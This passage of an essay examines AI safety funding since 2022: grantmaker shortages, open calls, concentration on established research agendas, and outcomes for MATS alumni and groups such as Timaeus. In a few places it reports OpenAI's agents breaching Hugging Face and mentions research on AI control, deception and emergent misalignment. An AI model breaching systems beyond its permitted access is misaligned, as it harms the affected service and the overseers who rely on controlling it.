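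In June the fund said it was too early to tell whether the new projects would succeed, and five months later it no longer existed. Abundant funding lasted about nine months, which is hardly long enough for a capable founder to hire a team and far too short to test whether people become leads after years of practice.

### The tight year that followed

After the bankruptcy, some promised grants never arrived, and some groups held on to the money they had received in case the courts demanded it back. The Future Fund had also encouraged people to start projects, and many of those people then applied to the remaining funders. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that within a month or two, promising applications exceeded the money available, a reversal of the usual situation. The post relied mostly on what grantmakers said in conversation and left open whether the change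 would last.

The Long-Term Future Fund provides firmer evidence. In 2023 it put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that met its bar. Its grantmakers had already judged these applicants good enough, so the obstacle was money. One applicant had emailed twice in four months without a reply. An applicant in that position can't tell whether the fund doubts their ability or is waiting for a donation, and will probably take another job.

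Most of these people were not about to lead teams, though. The fund's median AI safety grant in 2022 was $19,000, compared with $239,000 at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The delay is therefore good evidence that a lack of money held back independent researchers and people in training, but weaker evidence that it held back leads.

Open Philanthropy also raised its funding bar after FTX collapsed. According to a commenter on the July post, it explained that there was less money in total. A founder who would have cleared the bar in early 2022 might have failed a year later with the same plan. When funders said in 2023 that a team was "below the bar", that judgment partly reflected how much money they had.

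Hobbhahn published his case for more organizations that September, and Open Philanthropy's program officer for technical AI safety replied underneath it. She said the foundation wanted to spend more on AI safety and would be excited to fund some new groups. But she was the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants. She had started in November 2022 and spent her first months on applicants, most of them professors, who had lost their funding when FTX collapsed. She had chosen not to announce an open call because she could not have kept up with the applications.

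She also said that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to retrain or take a doctorate, because new organizations, particularly those with younger and less experienced founders, often ran into complications that academic grants did not. This directly confirms the critics' point that a person may be good enough to fund as a researcher and still not get money to lead. But she was very uncertain how high the bar for founders should be, and nobody senior had had time to work out a policy. She therefore had to reconsider the question for each new founder's application, which took more of her time than a routine grant and made her more reluctant to start on it.

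### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy began hiring within weeks. *New roles on my team*, by the head of its technical team, mentions more than 20 openings across the foundation's work on global catastrophic risks, several of them in technical AI safety. Later, Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a second technical grantmaking team there, acknowledged that a lack of grantmakers had held the foundation back. But Favaloro also wrote that when the foundation looked for opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found.

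That is useful evidence that leads are scarce, especially as it comes from someone who was admitting a fault. But being "shovel-ready" requires a finished plan and a person free to start, and people who don't expect to get money seldom arrange either. Favaloro also didn't explain how the foundation had searched. If it mainly asked the advisers and grantees it already knew, it would have missed the same people that the Future Fund's staff missed before they recruited regrantors.

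In 2025 Open Philanthropy held an open call for technical research, and its three technical grant investigators handled more than $140 million of grants that year, about twice what the whole foundation had spent on AI safety in 2022. Much of the added money went to groups with established leads. In November 2025, Redwood Research received $36.6 million for work on AI control and related problems, as the technology news site TNW reported in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

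A very rough estimate of philanthropy for AI safety nonprofits in 2026 is $1.6 billion. Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion this year, but about half of that is for global health charities, and the rest has to cover AI and every other cause it supports. Even if Coefficient spent the entire second half on AI safety, other donors would have to supply about $600 million to reach the estimate. The total also depends on whether one counts policy groups and training programs, and whether one counts all of a three-year grant in its first year. A former Coefficient grantmaker expected more than $1 billion, so the estimate is probably the right order of magnitude.

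Donors expect much more money to become available once Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said that wealth from AI could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. The figure is a projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion. Giving away a tenth of that each year would yield $37 billion. Both listings were still only planned when TNW covered Berger's remarks, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. The plans had changed what funders were preparing for, but the listings could not explain the growth in grants up to then. Even after a listing, employees usually have to wait some months before they can sell shares, and someone then has to decide whom to fund.

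The fivefold growth in the number of MATS mentors may not be due to the new money, because many mentors work at AI companies, which would have grown whatever philanthropists did. The most important number is how many people lead independent programs, but nobody has counted them year by year, so it cannot yet be compared with the growth in funding.

### What the open calls received

| Open call | Applications | Awards | Share funded | Total |
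|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, 2022 (all causes) | Over 1,700 | 69 | 4% | About $26 million |
| OpenAI, launched 2023 | – | – | Below 2%, by Oxford's account | $10 million |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | About 7.5% | £27 million |

OpenAI designed its *Superalignment Fast Grants* to attract newcomers. The program offered between $100,000 and $2 million to university labs, nonprofits and individuals, required no previous work on alignment, and promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Doctoral students could get $150,000 for a year, half of it for their own living costs. If fewer than 2 percent of applications were indeed funded, there were more than 50 for every grant. That low rate is weak evidence about the quality of the applications, because the $10 million budget would have covered only 100 grants even if each had been the minimum size.

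One of the winning projects shows how hard it is to tell new leads from established ones in a list of awards. Oxford's Department of Engineering Science announced in November 2024, in *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research*, that Philip Torr, a senior professor, was the project's principal investigator. But the proposal's core research agenda belonged to Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student, and the grant was to fund his work. The money formally went to an established lead, although it let a newcomer choose the direction, under two experienced supervisors and without a team of his own. If many awards were like this, grant lists would understate how often funders back new people's ideas.

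The UK's call brought in a different kind of newcomer. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers saw the full proposals. It funded 59 percent of the shortlist, while the Future Fund funded 18 percent of the applications its first reviewers thought worth a close look. AISI's harsher first cut explains some of the difference, but its help to applicants may explain some too. One of the Future Fund's most common complaints was that proposals were too vague, and a funder with enough staff can help applicants fix that.

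AISI describes three of the projects in detail. One is at LawZero, the nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, among the best-known researchers in AI. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead another, on designing rules and incentives for AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford lead the third, on making the results of AI training more predictable. None of these leads needed to learn how to run a research program. The two economists in particular are the sort of experienced outsiders safety organizations hesitate to hire, and a grant let them start without being hired. AISI also offers each project an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. AISI picked these three projects to show the range of its grants, so they may not be typical of the other 57. The results of the three projects will take years to judge.

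The project also provides some evidence that money was the limit. It began with a little over £15 million, and OpenAI, Microsoft and others later raised the total to £27 million. The average grant was about £450,000, so the original sum would have paid for about 33 projects. The new donors perhaps made 27 more possible, but AISI might have made smaller grants without them, or lowered its standards to use the extra money. AISI said the scale and breadth of the applications made it optimistic about what the field could achieve with sustained support.

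AISI has not kept to the schedule it first gave for this support. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round, which AISI expected to open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to run other academic grants. OpenAI's support after its call was even less steady. TNW's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* recounts a New Yorker report that the company had dissolved its superalignment team. OpenAI's newer fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, pays outside researchers to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset with help from OpenAI mentors. That may be good training, but it doesn't replace money to build a group. People who might leave a secure post to lead safety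 research have good reason to distrust such irregular funding.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* instead asked for proposals in research areas that the foundation had chosen with its technical advisers. Setting the areas in advance makes proposals easier to compare and suits people who can lead work on a question somebody else has chosen.

*How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* is a rare account of how a grantmaker judged open applications. It describes a much smaller round, in which one person tried to fund research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Over 100 people asked for between $1,000 and $300,000, and the grantmaker's first impression was that about three quarters of the proposals were not promising. The post also advises against funding proposals that are merely adequate, because most of the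 benefit comes from a few outstanding successes. That advice is sensible if grantmakers can recognize future successes from an application. Employers are not very good at this even though they see far more of a candidate, and a grantmaker who is no better will reject some of the best projects as merely adequate.

### Caution, staff shortages and one large funder

A first-time founder may fail to get funding because a grantmaker dislikes risk, because nobody had time to investigate the proposal, or because the field's main donor doesn't want to support that kind of work and no other funder is large enough to step in. Critics tend to call all three risk aversion, but hiring more grantmakers would mainly help founders whose proposals nobody had time to investigate.

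In March 2026 a former Coefficient grantmaker estimated that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The grantmaker spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. To distribute $1.6 billion a year, each of them would have to grant $27 million to $53 million. A new group of five would cost $0.5 million to $1.5 million on Hobbhahn's figures, so granting even the lower sum would mean investigating and approving 18 to 54 such groups a year. A single grant the size of Redwood's would use up the money. A busy grantmaker will therefore favour large, established groups, even one who doesn't dislike risk. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* noticed this in 2023, and guessed that granting $1 million to a well-known organization took about as much work as granting $10,000 to an unknown individual.

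The former grantmaker regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody could evaluate them properly. Coefficient also paused its open call for AI governance, partly so that staff could spend more time looking for projects themselves. The former grantmaker was urging readers to become grantmakers, which is a reason to expect some exaggeration, but the account matches what Open Philanthropy's program officer said in 2023 and what Favaloro admitted. The shortage of grantmaking staff is the best documented obstacle to new founders.

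Grantmakers explain their own shortage of staff much as research organizations do. They say that few competent people want the job full-time, and that a part-timer takes as long to assess as a full-timer. Assessing candidates also takes time from staff who are already overworked, and high salaries at a charity make donors suspicious. Grantmaking may therefore have its own "lack of talent," caused partly by pay and partly by high hiring standards, which makes the shortage of research leads worse.

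Dependence on one funder is harder to fix by hiring. Commenters on the July 2023 post agreed that most of the field's money came from Open Philanthropy, directly or indirectly. One believed that about two thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's money had historically come from there too, although another estimate for 2022 was 40 percent. The Long-Term Future Fund makes its own decisions, so applicants get a second opinion, but its budget still depends heavily on Open Philanthropy. A commenter from FAR.AI credited Open Philanthropy with handling its position carefully, for instance by giving groups a final grant when it stopped supporting them, but still thought the arrangement was unhealthy.

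A donor's wishes can also restrict what the staff may recommend. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, claims that since about 2023 a grant has had to look obviously safe for the donors' reputation, because staff and donors communicate badly. According to Longterm Wiki, which summarizes his claim, Open Philanthropy answered in writing but declined to take part in a recorded discussion. This is one critic's account, and it concerns controversial work more than untested researchers. Good Ventures did exclude some subjects, though it has since become willing to consider some of them.

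There is less evidence that funders are simply averse to risk with new leads. The strongest evidence is the higher bar for founders in 2023. Open Philanthropy did, however, give $250,000 in 2019 to a side project by Stanford-affiliated students, which later became MATS. Funders tend to remember their successful bets, so this example cannot show how often they make such bets, but the public grant records of Coefficient could. Coefficient's technical team has grown from one person to at least three since 2023. If the share of grants going to first-time founders rose as the team grew, lack of staff time was probably the main obstacle. If the extra staff mostly made larger grants to the same groups, the critics' case would be much stronger.

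### The harm a bad grant can do

Hobbhahn thought little would be lost if half of all new groups failed. Grantmakers reply that some failures cost more than the grant.

A group that starts in safety might later help speed up AI development. Hobbhahn agreed that funders should watch for this, but argued in 2023 that a group with less than about $50 million could not train models near the frontier anyway. His argument covers groups that might become competitors, but not small teams that publish techniques larger companies can use. For those, he suggested consulting trusted outsiders before publishing. Experienced leads can pose both risks too. The best-known safety-minded grant that may have backfired went to OpenAI, whose founders were already well known.

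Weak groups could also damage the field's ability to recognize good ones. A commenter on the July 2023 post compared alignment with cancer research. Much cancer research may be useless, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment has no equivalent. If generous funding filled the field with researchers whose projects only looked relevant, this majority would review one another's papers and grant applications, and good leads would find it harder to get support. This extends Kidd's concern about a single team that wastes a year without noticing, and it is the most serious reason for a high bar. But the commenter was discussing a hypothetical $100 billion a year of public money, about 60 times the estimate for 2026. Twenty starter grants of $1 million each would be little more than 1 percent of that estimate, and could hardly have the same effect.

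The Future Fund's regranting offers a little evidence about how common harmful proposals are. Its staff found few proposals they considered ill-advised or harmful, and fewer than they had expected. They also admitted that they had probably rejected some good proposals when they were unsure about the risks. They made this judgement within four months of the fund's launch, so it covers only harm that could be foreseen.

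Open Philanthropy's program officer did not say what the complications with young founders were. They might have included mismanagement, quarrels or founders needing a lot of advice from busy staff. Some of these would justify a higher bar, while others would call for an experienced administrator or a part-time adviser. Funders often cannot discuss particular cases without embarrassing a grantee, but if they published how often each kind of problem occurred, others could judge whether the caution is proportionate.

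### Money for a group's first year

Grants on the scale of Hobbhahn's starter package, $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, now exist. The Alignment Project awarded between £50,000 and £1 million. In March 2026 the directory *Funding* (2026) listed two programs from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. One offered up to $5 million for research on trustworthy AI, enough to support five people for more than three years at Hobbhahn's highest rate. The other offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. The directory also listed the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects.

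Hobbhahn's junior groups could start with borrowed ideas, but these grants pay for a particular piece of research, which the applicant has to describe convincingly in advance. This favours professors, who regularly write such proposals and can use their university's laboratory and administration, over people who could learn to lead during the year.

Timing is also a problem. Both Schmidt Sciences programs closed in May 2026, and the Alignment Project is closed too. A founder ready to start this October would have to wait for another call or approach a grantmaker directly, which is much easier for people grantmakers already know. Venture capital is available all year, but it requires a product. A few programs, such as Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab, help new founders start safety organizations, but they are small compared with the sums now entering the field.

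Funders could lower the cost of a mistake by paying in stages. Hobbhahn suggested that a cautious foundation could first support an informal working group and let it become an organization later. Coefficient's grantmakers can already make the second half of a grant depend on agreed results. For a team of five at Hobbhahn's highest rate, a first stage of six months would put $750,000 at risk instead of $1.5 million. But a grantmaker would have to review the group twice in a year, which would take more of the staff time that funders say they lack.

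## Whether funders and employers favour established agendas

A count of research leads depends on which research is included. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), a yearly list of the agendas people are pursuing, initially left out Steven Byrnes, who studies how the human brain produces social instincts and whether developers could build something similar into an AI. The omission was unintentional, and he was added after he mentioned it in a comment, but anyone who used the list to count leads before then would have missed him.

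Critics make the stronger claim that people with unusual agendas don't count as leads because few funders or employers want the research they would lead. Kidd argues for more leads so that the field can pursue many different agendas. If funders and employers recognize only people who will extend existing agendas, some of the leads he wants may already be working in the field.

Employers can reply that an independent researcher like Byrnes, who has a theory of social instincts, doesn't help them when they need someone to lead eight engineers working on evaluations. Byrnes also does only part of a lead's job if he has nobody to supervise, though that may be a result of what funders want.

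### How conformity can arise unintentionally

A funder can narrow the field by telling people what to apply for. In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 research areas, starred its favourites and marked some others with a dagger. It warned that proposals on the dagger topics would face a high bar and encouraged applicants with more than one idea to avoid them. That advice saves people from writing hopeless applications, but it also gives a researcher whose best idea is on a dagger topic good reason to propose their second best. The foundation would then receive its strongest applications on the starred topics and might conclude that the most capable researchers work on them.

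Mentors can have a similar effect, because they choose fellows who suit their own projects. In an invented example, suppose a tenth of would-be mentors work on unusual topics, and a fellowship accepts 30 percent of them as mentors and 60 percent of the rest. About 5 percent of its mentors will then work on unusual topics. If fellows take up their mentors' topics and later apply to be mentors themselves, the share drops below 3 percent in the next round at the same acceptance rates.

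MATS's choice of mentors for winter 2024–25 doesn't show a preference for established agendas. MATS was more selective about interpretability, one of the largest areas in the field, than about oversight and control, though control is also fairly well known.

Reviewers can also favour familiar work without being prejudiced against unfamiliar work. In another invented example, a reviewer's judgments correlate at 0.6 with the true value of familiar proposals and at 0.4 with that of unfamiliar ones. Both groups are equally good, and she funds only proposals she expects to be at least one standard deviation above average. About 160 in every 1,000 of each group actually are that good. Because she knows she judges unfamiliar work less accurately, she sensibly keeps her estimates of it closer to the average. She therefore funds 48 of every 1,000 familiar proposals and only 6 of every 1,000 unfamiliar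 ones.

A small first grant would help a grantmaker more with unfamiliar proposals, since she has more to learn about them. A second reviewer would help only if that person knew things she didn't. The former head of an AI policy group looked up the staff of five large AI safety funders and found almost nobody who had been a grantmaker outside effective altruism. He wanted funders to score applications against written criteria. This would let applicants see what a funder prefers, but if the criteria gave points for publications, they would favour established topics more consistently than before.

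### The case for adding to existing agendas

The preference for Iterators over Connectors that MATS found among employers in 2024, and inferred among funders of independent research, fits the critics' account.

One reader of that study objected that each additional person contributes less to a research direction, and that if 100 people already do interpretability research, they have probably taken the easiest problems. yams replied that many existing agendas could each absorb more than 100 additional Iterators if they had enough managers, and that the reader's figure of 100 should be a few orders of magnitude higher. Two orders of magnitude would mean 10,000 people, far more than work in the whole field, so on this view funders lose little by concentrating on established agendas.

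But a long list of useful experiments doesn't show that the next experiment is worth more than a first attempt at something else. yams also thought that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more together than 30 Iterators alone.

### Where the staff are

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives the best picture of how researchers are spread across research agendas. It covers about 70 agendas over the year to November 2025. It estimates full-time-equivalent staff for most of them and names funders for many, but gives no funding totals. The table adds up its staff estimates for five parts of the field. Some people work on several agendas, so the totals may count them more than once.

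| Part of the field | Agendas | Staff | Agendas that list Coefficient Giving as a funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | 1 | Over 500 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 380–930 | 6 |
| Evaluations and attacks on models | 12 | Over 360 | 8 |
| Systems of several AIs, or AI and society | 6 | 40–65 | 1 |
| Theory | 9 | 14–73 (one agenda has no estimate) | 1 |

Iterative alignment means adjusting a model's training until its outputs improve. Most of the industry pays for it because companies need it to make a usable product, so its size is weak evidence of what safety funders prefer. Arb Research calls this agenda "leaderless", so it could keep growing without anyone new to direct it.

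Theory is a better test, because companies have less commercial reason to pay for it. The highest estimate of the number of people working on theory is below 100, the lowest estimate for reverse engineering neural networks, which is only one of 14 interpretability agendas. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), also lists 24 agendas that might help with specifying human values and only six that might help with building an AI that accepts correction.

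Still, the field probably wouldn't have 70 agendas if its funders supported only established ideas. By the review's upper estimates, 18 of these agendas have ten or fewer people working on them. If each has at least one person who sets its direction, they add a noticeable number of possible leads to a small field. Nobody has checked how many of those people could run a team or want to.

The review probably undercounts unusual work. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody could already write a paper about. An agenda that exists only in private documents would not appear, however good its lead. Coefficient Giving also funded the review, though there is no sign that this affected its contents.

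### What researchers think of the field's coverage

Alignment researchers seem to think their field is missing something. In early 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the views of about 125 of them. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop worked at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. They recruited nearly all respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the field, and gave $40 to an AI safety organization for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30 and about 40 percent had been in the field for two years or more, but 18 percent were leading or helping to lead an alignment organization.

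Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, then predicted how the community as a whole would answer. They generally did not believe that alignment research was on track to solve alignment, or that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They rated evaluations and interpretability highest among research directions, then practical methods such as fine-tuning, then getting AI to solve alignment, and finally theory.

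Someone can want broader coverage and still think interpretability is the best single bet. Berg and colleagues suspect another reason for the ranking, which is that people favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. They didn't ask respondents about this, and they have an interest in the answer because AE Studio pursues what it calls neglected approaches.

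The researchers predicted the ranking accurately, which is evidence against a large hidden demand for theory, at least among people who answer such surveys. If many of them had privately admired theory but kept quiet because they thought everyone else dismissed it, they would have rated it higher than they expected others to. Their accuracy also means that applicants already know which topics are popular, so a funder doesn't have to tell them.

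The survey has a more basic problem as a test of whether the field is pursuing the right approaches, because its list of directions came from an earlier edition of the yearly review. Respondents could not rate an approach that the review had missed. They could say that the coverage was poor, but that question did not let them say what was missing. The results are also more than two years old.

### Donations from Anthropic's shareholders

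New donors could widen or narrow the range of agendas. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would come to about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Employees have pledged shares too. In 2026 one critic warned that this money would favour Anthropic's own view of AI risk. The critic described this as the view that enough money and talent can solve alignment within a few years, that more advanced models make the problem easier to study, and that technical research does more good than treaties or protest. The critic expected the money to pay for many researchers working in or alongside AI companies, while people who want the companies to stop would lose influence.

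The person the critic was replying to wanted more people to advise these donors, and agreed that most of the money would probably go to technical work. The critic mainly feared that activism would suffer, so the money might well be good for research leads as a group. Among technical leads, those who want to study today's models would probably gain the most. A lead who wanted to show that Anthropic's approach cannot work might find these donors harder to persuade.

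Nobody can check the prediction until the donors have given much more of this money away. The pledges are not legally binding, and an Anthropic employee warned in the same discussion against counting on a stock market listing. Several thousand shareholders might disagree with one another more than the staff of one foundation. Coefficient Giving, the main funder, has itself asked for more independent funders. It estimated that the AI safety grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends in the area. But many of the funding gaps it has described concern politics and work outside the United States, so the estimate is weak evidence that good research agendas are going without money.

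### New ideas that spread quickly

Funders and researchers take up new ideas when they are easy to test. In 2025 researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly in general, a result they called emergent misalignment. By the end of November, Arb Research estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on it, with more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving. Other groups could repeat the experiment, vary it and look inside the models for a cause. This rapid growth suggests that slow feedback holds back an idea more than novelty does, though it probably helped that one of the researchers, Owain Evans, was already well known.

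Concentration can therefore reflect good results, but it can also persist after disappointing ones. Sparse coding is a method for breaking a network's internal activity into features that people can recognize. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team published negative results on practical tasks and gave this work a lower priority. Arb Research lists those results among the critiques of sparse coding, yet estimated that 50 to 100 people worked on it and that "everyone, roughly" funded it. Researchers and funders may have good reasons to continue, since one team's results don't settle the matter and the method's supporters had at least made testable claims.

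### A bad idea or an unwelcome one

Developmental interpretability is an unusual agenda that grew without support from the largest funders. Its researchers study how a network changes during training. They use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to estimate how complex the network's solution is as training proceeds. When the estimate shifts, they examine what the network has just learned. They hope eventually to catch deception or a dangerous ability as it forms.

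Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people work on the agenda. The funders it lists are Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; and EA Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund. The list doesn't include any AI company or Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), though some of the Long-Term Future Fund's money has come from the latter. Two of the agenda's main researchers, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, also work on data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. Other groups have their own methods for this, so someone who doubts the agenda's underlying theory can still compare the results. Good results wouldn't show that the agenda will detect deception, but they would give funders some evidence to judge it by.

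Agent foundations has had more trouble getting funded. Its researchers try to define mathematically what an agent is, what it means for an agent to pursue a goal, and what it would mean for a very powerful agent to share people's goals. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in January 2025 that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding organizations in the community around LessWrong, including MIRI, where much of this work began. Arb Research names no funder for the agenda, which is weak evidence of neglect because it also names none for AI control, despite Redwood's large grant.

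Funders also support some abstract theory. The learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, had only three people but four listed funders, including Coefficient Giving and AISI. Funders who turn down an agent foundations proposal may therefore be objecting to that particular plan rather than to abstract theory in general.

Critics usually object that nobody can tell whether the work is making progress. A mathematician can check a proof, but not whether the theorem will apply to an AI that nobody has built. Supporters can fairly answer that results from experiments on today's models may not apply to later models either. But an experiment can at least show that a method fails now, whereas researchers can go on proving correct theorems for decades without discovering that their theory is irrelevant.

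A bad idea should eventually fail by standards that its own supporters accept. Before making a grant, a funder could ask an agent foundations researcher to name a result that would count as progress within two years. The result might be a definition of "goal" that gives the same answer when two groups apply it separately to the same small trained network. If the groups kept disagreeing, and the researcher responded each time with a new definition, the funder would have a good reason to stop funding the work. If the researcher could not name such a result, the funder would have no way to find out whether the idea was right.

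Funders could ask reviewers who reject an idea's premises whether the plan would be sensible if the premises were true. If the reviewers say yes, the idea is more likely to be merely unwelcome. Funders could also ask reviewers to score the applicant's ability to lead separately from the research direction, whereas MATS's advisers gave each would-be mentor a single rating. The critics have in mind applicants who would score high on leadership and low on direction, and a funder that kept both scores could count them.

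## What became of people given the chance to lead

The most direct way to find out whether capable leads are going unused is to back people who have never led and see how they do. Funders and training programs have backed quite a few such people since 2022, but nobody planned it as an experiment, so the records are incomplete.

A new lead's program is productive if other researchers build on its work, the team outlasts its first grant, and some of the people it trains go on to lead. The first two can happen within about two years. The third probably takes at least five, because junior researchers need years of practice before they can lead. It is therefore too early to judge someone who started in 2023 by that standard.

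Even a judgment made after two years can be wrong. By 2023 Redwood had shrunk and was attracting criticism. Hobbhahn defended it as a mostly successful experiment and argued that, at worst, it had produced very talented researchers. Redwood has since won the $36.6 million grant for its work on control. It also investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). A funder who looked at Redwood only in 2023 might have concluded that it had failed, although Redwood is a well-known example partly because it recovered.

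### MATS alumni

MATS said in its call for applications to its ninth round that 80 percent of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10 percent had co-founded active start-ups in the field. MATS produced these figures itself and used them to attract applicants.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), published under the forum pseudonym utilistrutil, reported that 78 percent of the 72 alumni who answered its survey were doing alignment research. Only 46 percent of alumni from the first four rounds replied, so there were about 157 in all. The true share would be 36 percent if everyone who didn't reply had left the field and 90 percent if they had all stayed. It is probably nearer the top of that range, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

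Work in AI safety can also be precarious. MATS lets some fellows continue their projects for several months after a round ends. It found that 61 percent of one such group from 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. A third of the group were doing independent research, 6 percent had jobs at technical safety organizations, and 17 percent had found no job. Few of them, then, had moved into a job supervising anyone.

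The 10 percent figure is closer to a count of leads, but a founder may not lead research. It is also a share of people, so an organization with three co-founders from MATS counts three times. MATS had trained about 450 people when it published the figure. Excluding the 175 in the two rounds that ended in 2025 leaves roughly 275 alumni, about 28 of them founders. If each organization had two or three of these founders, they would have started between 9 and 14 organizations. MATS named six: Apollo Research, Atla AI, Timaeus, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs. The list includes both research groups and companies with products to sell, and a co-founder may run operations or sales.

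MATS counted only active organizations, so we can't work out the survival rate from its count. It would have reported the same 10 percent whether 30 alumni had tried to found something and 28 had succeeded, or 90 had tried and more than two thirds had failed. Being active is also a low standard, since a group can exist for years without publishing anything that others use.

If half of the 28 founders set a research direction, about 5 percent of MATS's early fellows became leads by founding something, the same share as in the invented example of 1,000 applicants. But MATS had already picked these fellows from a larger pool, so the share among all applicants could be much lower. It could also be higher, because some alumni lead teams inside AI companies and others may have wanted to start a group but never got the money.

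In the third quarter of 2025 MATS surveyed its alumni again about what the program had done for them. Greater research or technical skill got 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The last three together got more than twice as many mentions as skill. This fits the filtering explanation, since a program that mainly gives people a credential and a reference helps them past employers' filters. But people may find it easier to name the reference that got them a job than the judgment they picked up from a mentor, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

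The same survey gives some idea of how long alumni take to publish. Of 33 respondents whose latest round was in summer 2025, at about the time of the survey, 36 percent had published something since MATS. Among 73 from earlier rounds, about three quarters had, including 22 of the 30 from the previous winter. Many alumni therefore publish within a year, but an early paper is only a first step towards leading a research program and weak evidence that its author could run one.

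### The two projects Hobbhahn would have funded

In 2023 Hobbhahn named two projects he would have given at least $500,000 for a year. They were Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory and Kaarel Hänni's work on discovering latent knowledge, which means using a model's internal activity to find out which statements it represents as true. These cases are more informative than most success stories because he chose them before anyone knew how they would turn out.

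| | Hoogland's project | Hänni's project |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Timaeus | Cadenza Labs |
| Team in autumn 2023 | Four people | Four people |
| Money in autumn 2023 | $145,000 | Its grant had just ended |
| What came next | Eight people and about $2.5 million for 2025 | A small part of the money it had asked for |
| Situation in 2026 | Merged into a larger organization | Helps run a competition in lie detection |

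Timaeus started with about $36,000 per person, roughly a third of the lowest sum in Hobbhahn's starter package. In its first months, it was openly unsure whether singular learning theory would be any use for real neural networks. Nobody knew whether the theory's central quantities could be estimated in large models, or whether its predictions held for language models.

By early 2025 Timaeus had reassuring answers to both, and its work met the ordinary standards for a research group. With researchers at the University of Melbourne and elsewhere, it found that small language models learn in distinct stages, some of which don't show up in the usual measure of training progress. It had also estimated its main measure of complexity in models with billions of parameters. One of its papers won a spotlight at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

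Its value for safety is less clear. Timaeus acknowledged in the same update that it had only recently become able to apply its methods to safety. It had begun two projects with AISI, one on telling whether a model had memorized test answers or could generalize. It hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements within 6 to 12 months.

In 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from AISI's alignment team to form Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders said that no nonprofit working on alignment theory, which would include Timaeus, had yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. They said they gave up a small, independent group partly because automating research takes more engineering than a small nonprofit can easily manage, and because AI companies may share their best models only with groups that have strong security. They also thought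 Timaeus's theory was not enough on its own, since it might show when to intervene in a model's training but not what behaviour to aim for.

It is hard to call this a failure, because the people who changed course still had money and staff. Hoogland is on Resolution's founding team. The organization he helped start no longer exists separately, but its people and research have more support than before.

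Yet Timaeus does not clearly show that untested people can lead. A newcomer helped build the organization, but its head of research was Daniel Murfet, an experienced academic who had left a tenured post in pure mathematics. Hobbhahn's suggestion that new groups borrow an agenda at first is compatible with this arrangement, though he was thinking of junior people who would learn to lead by themselves. The lesson for funders may be that a junior founder and a professor from another field can each supply what the other lacks.

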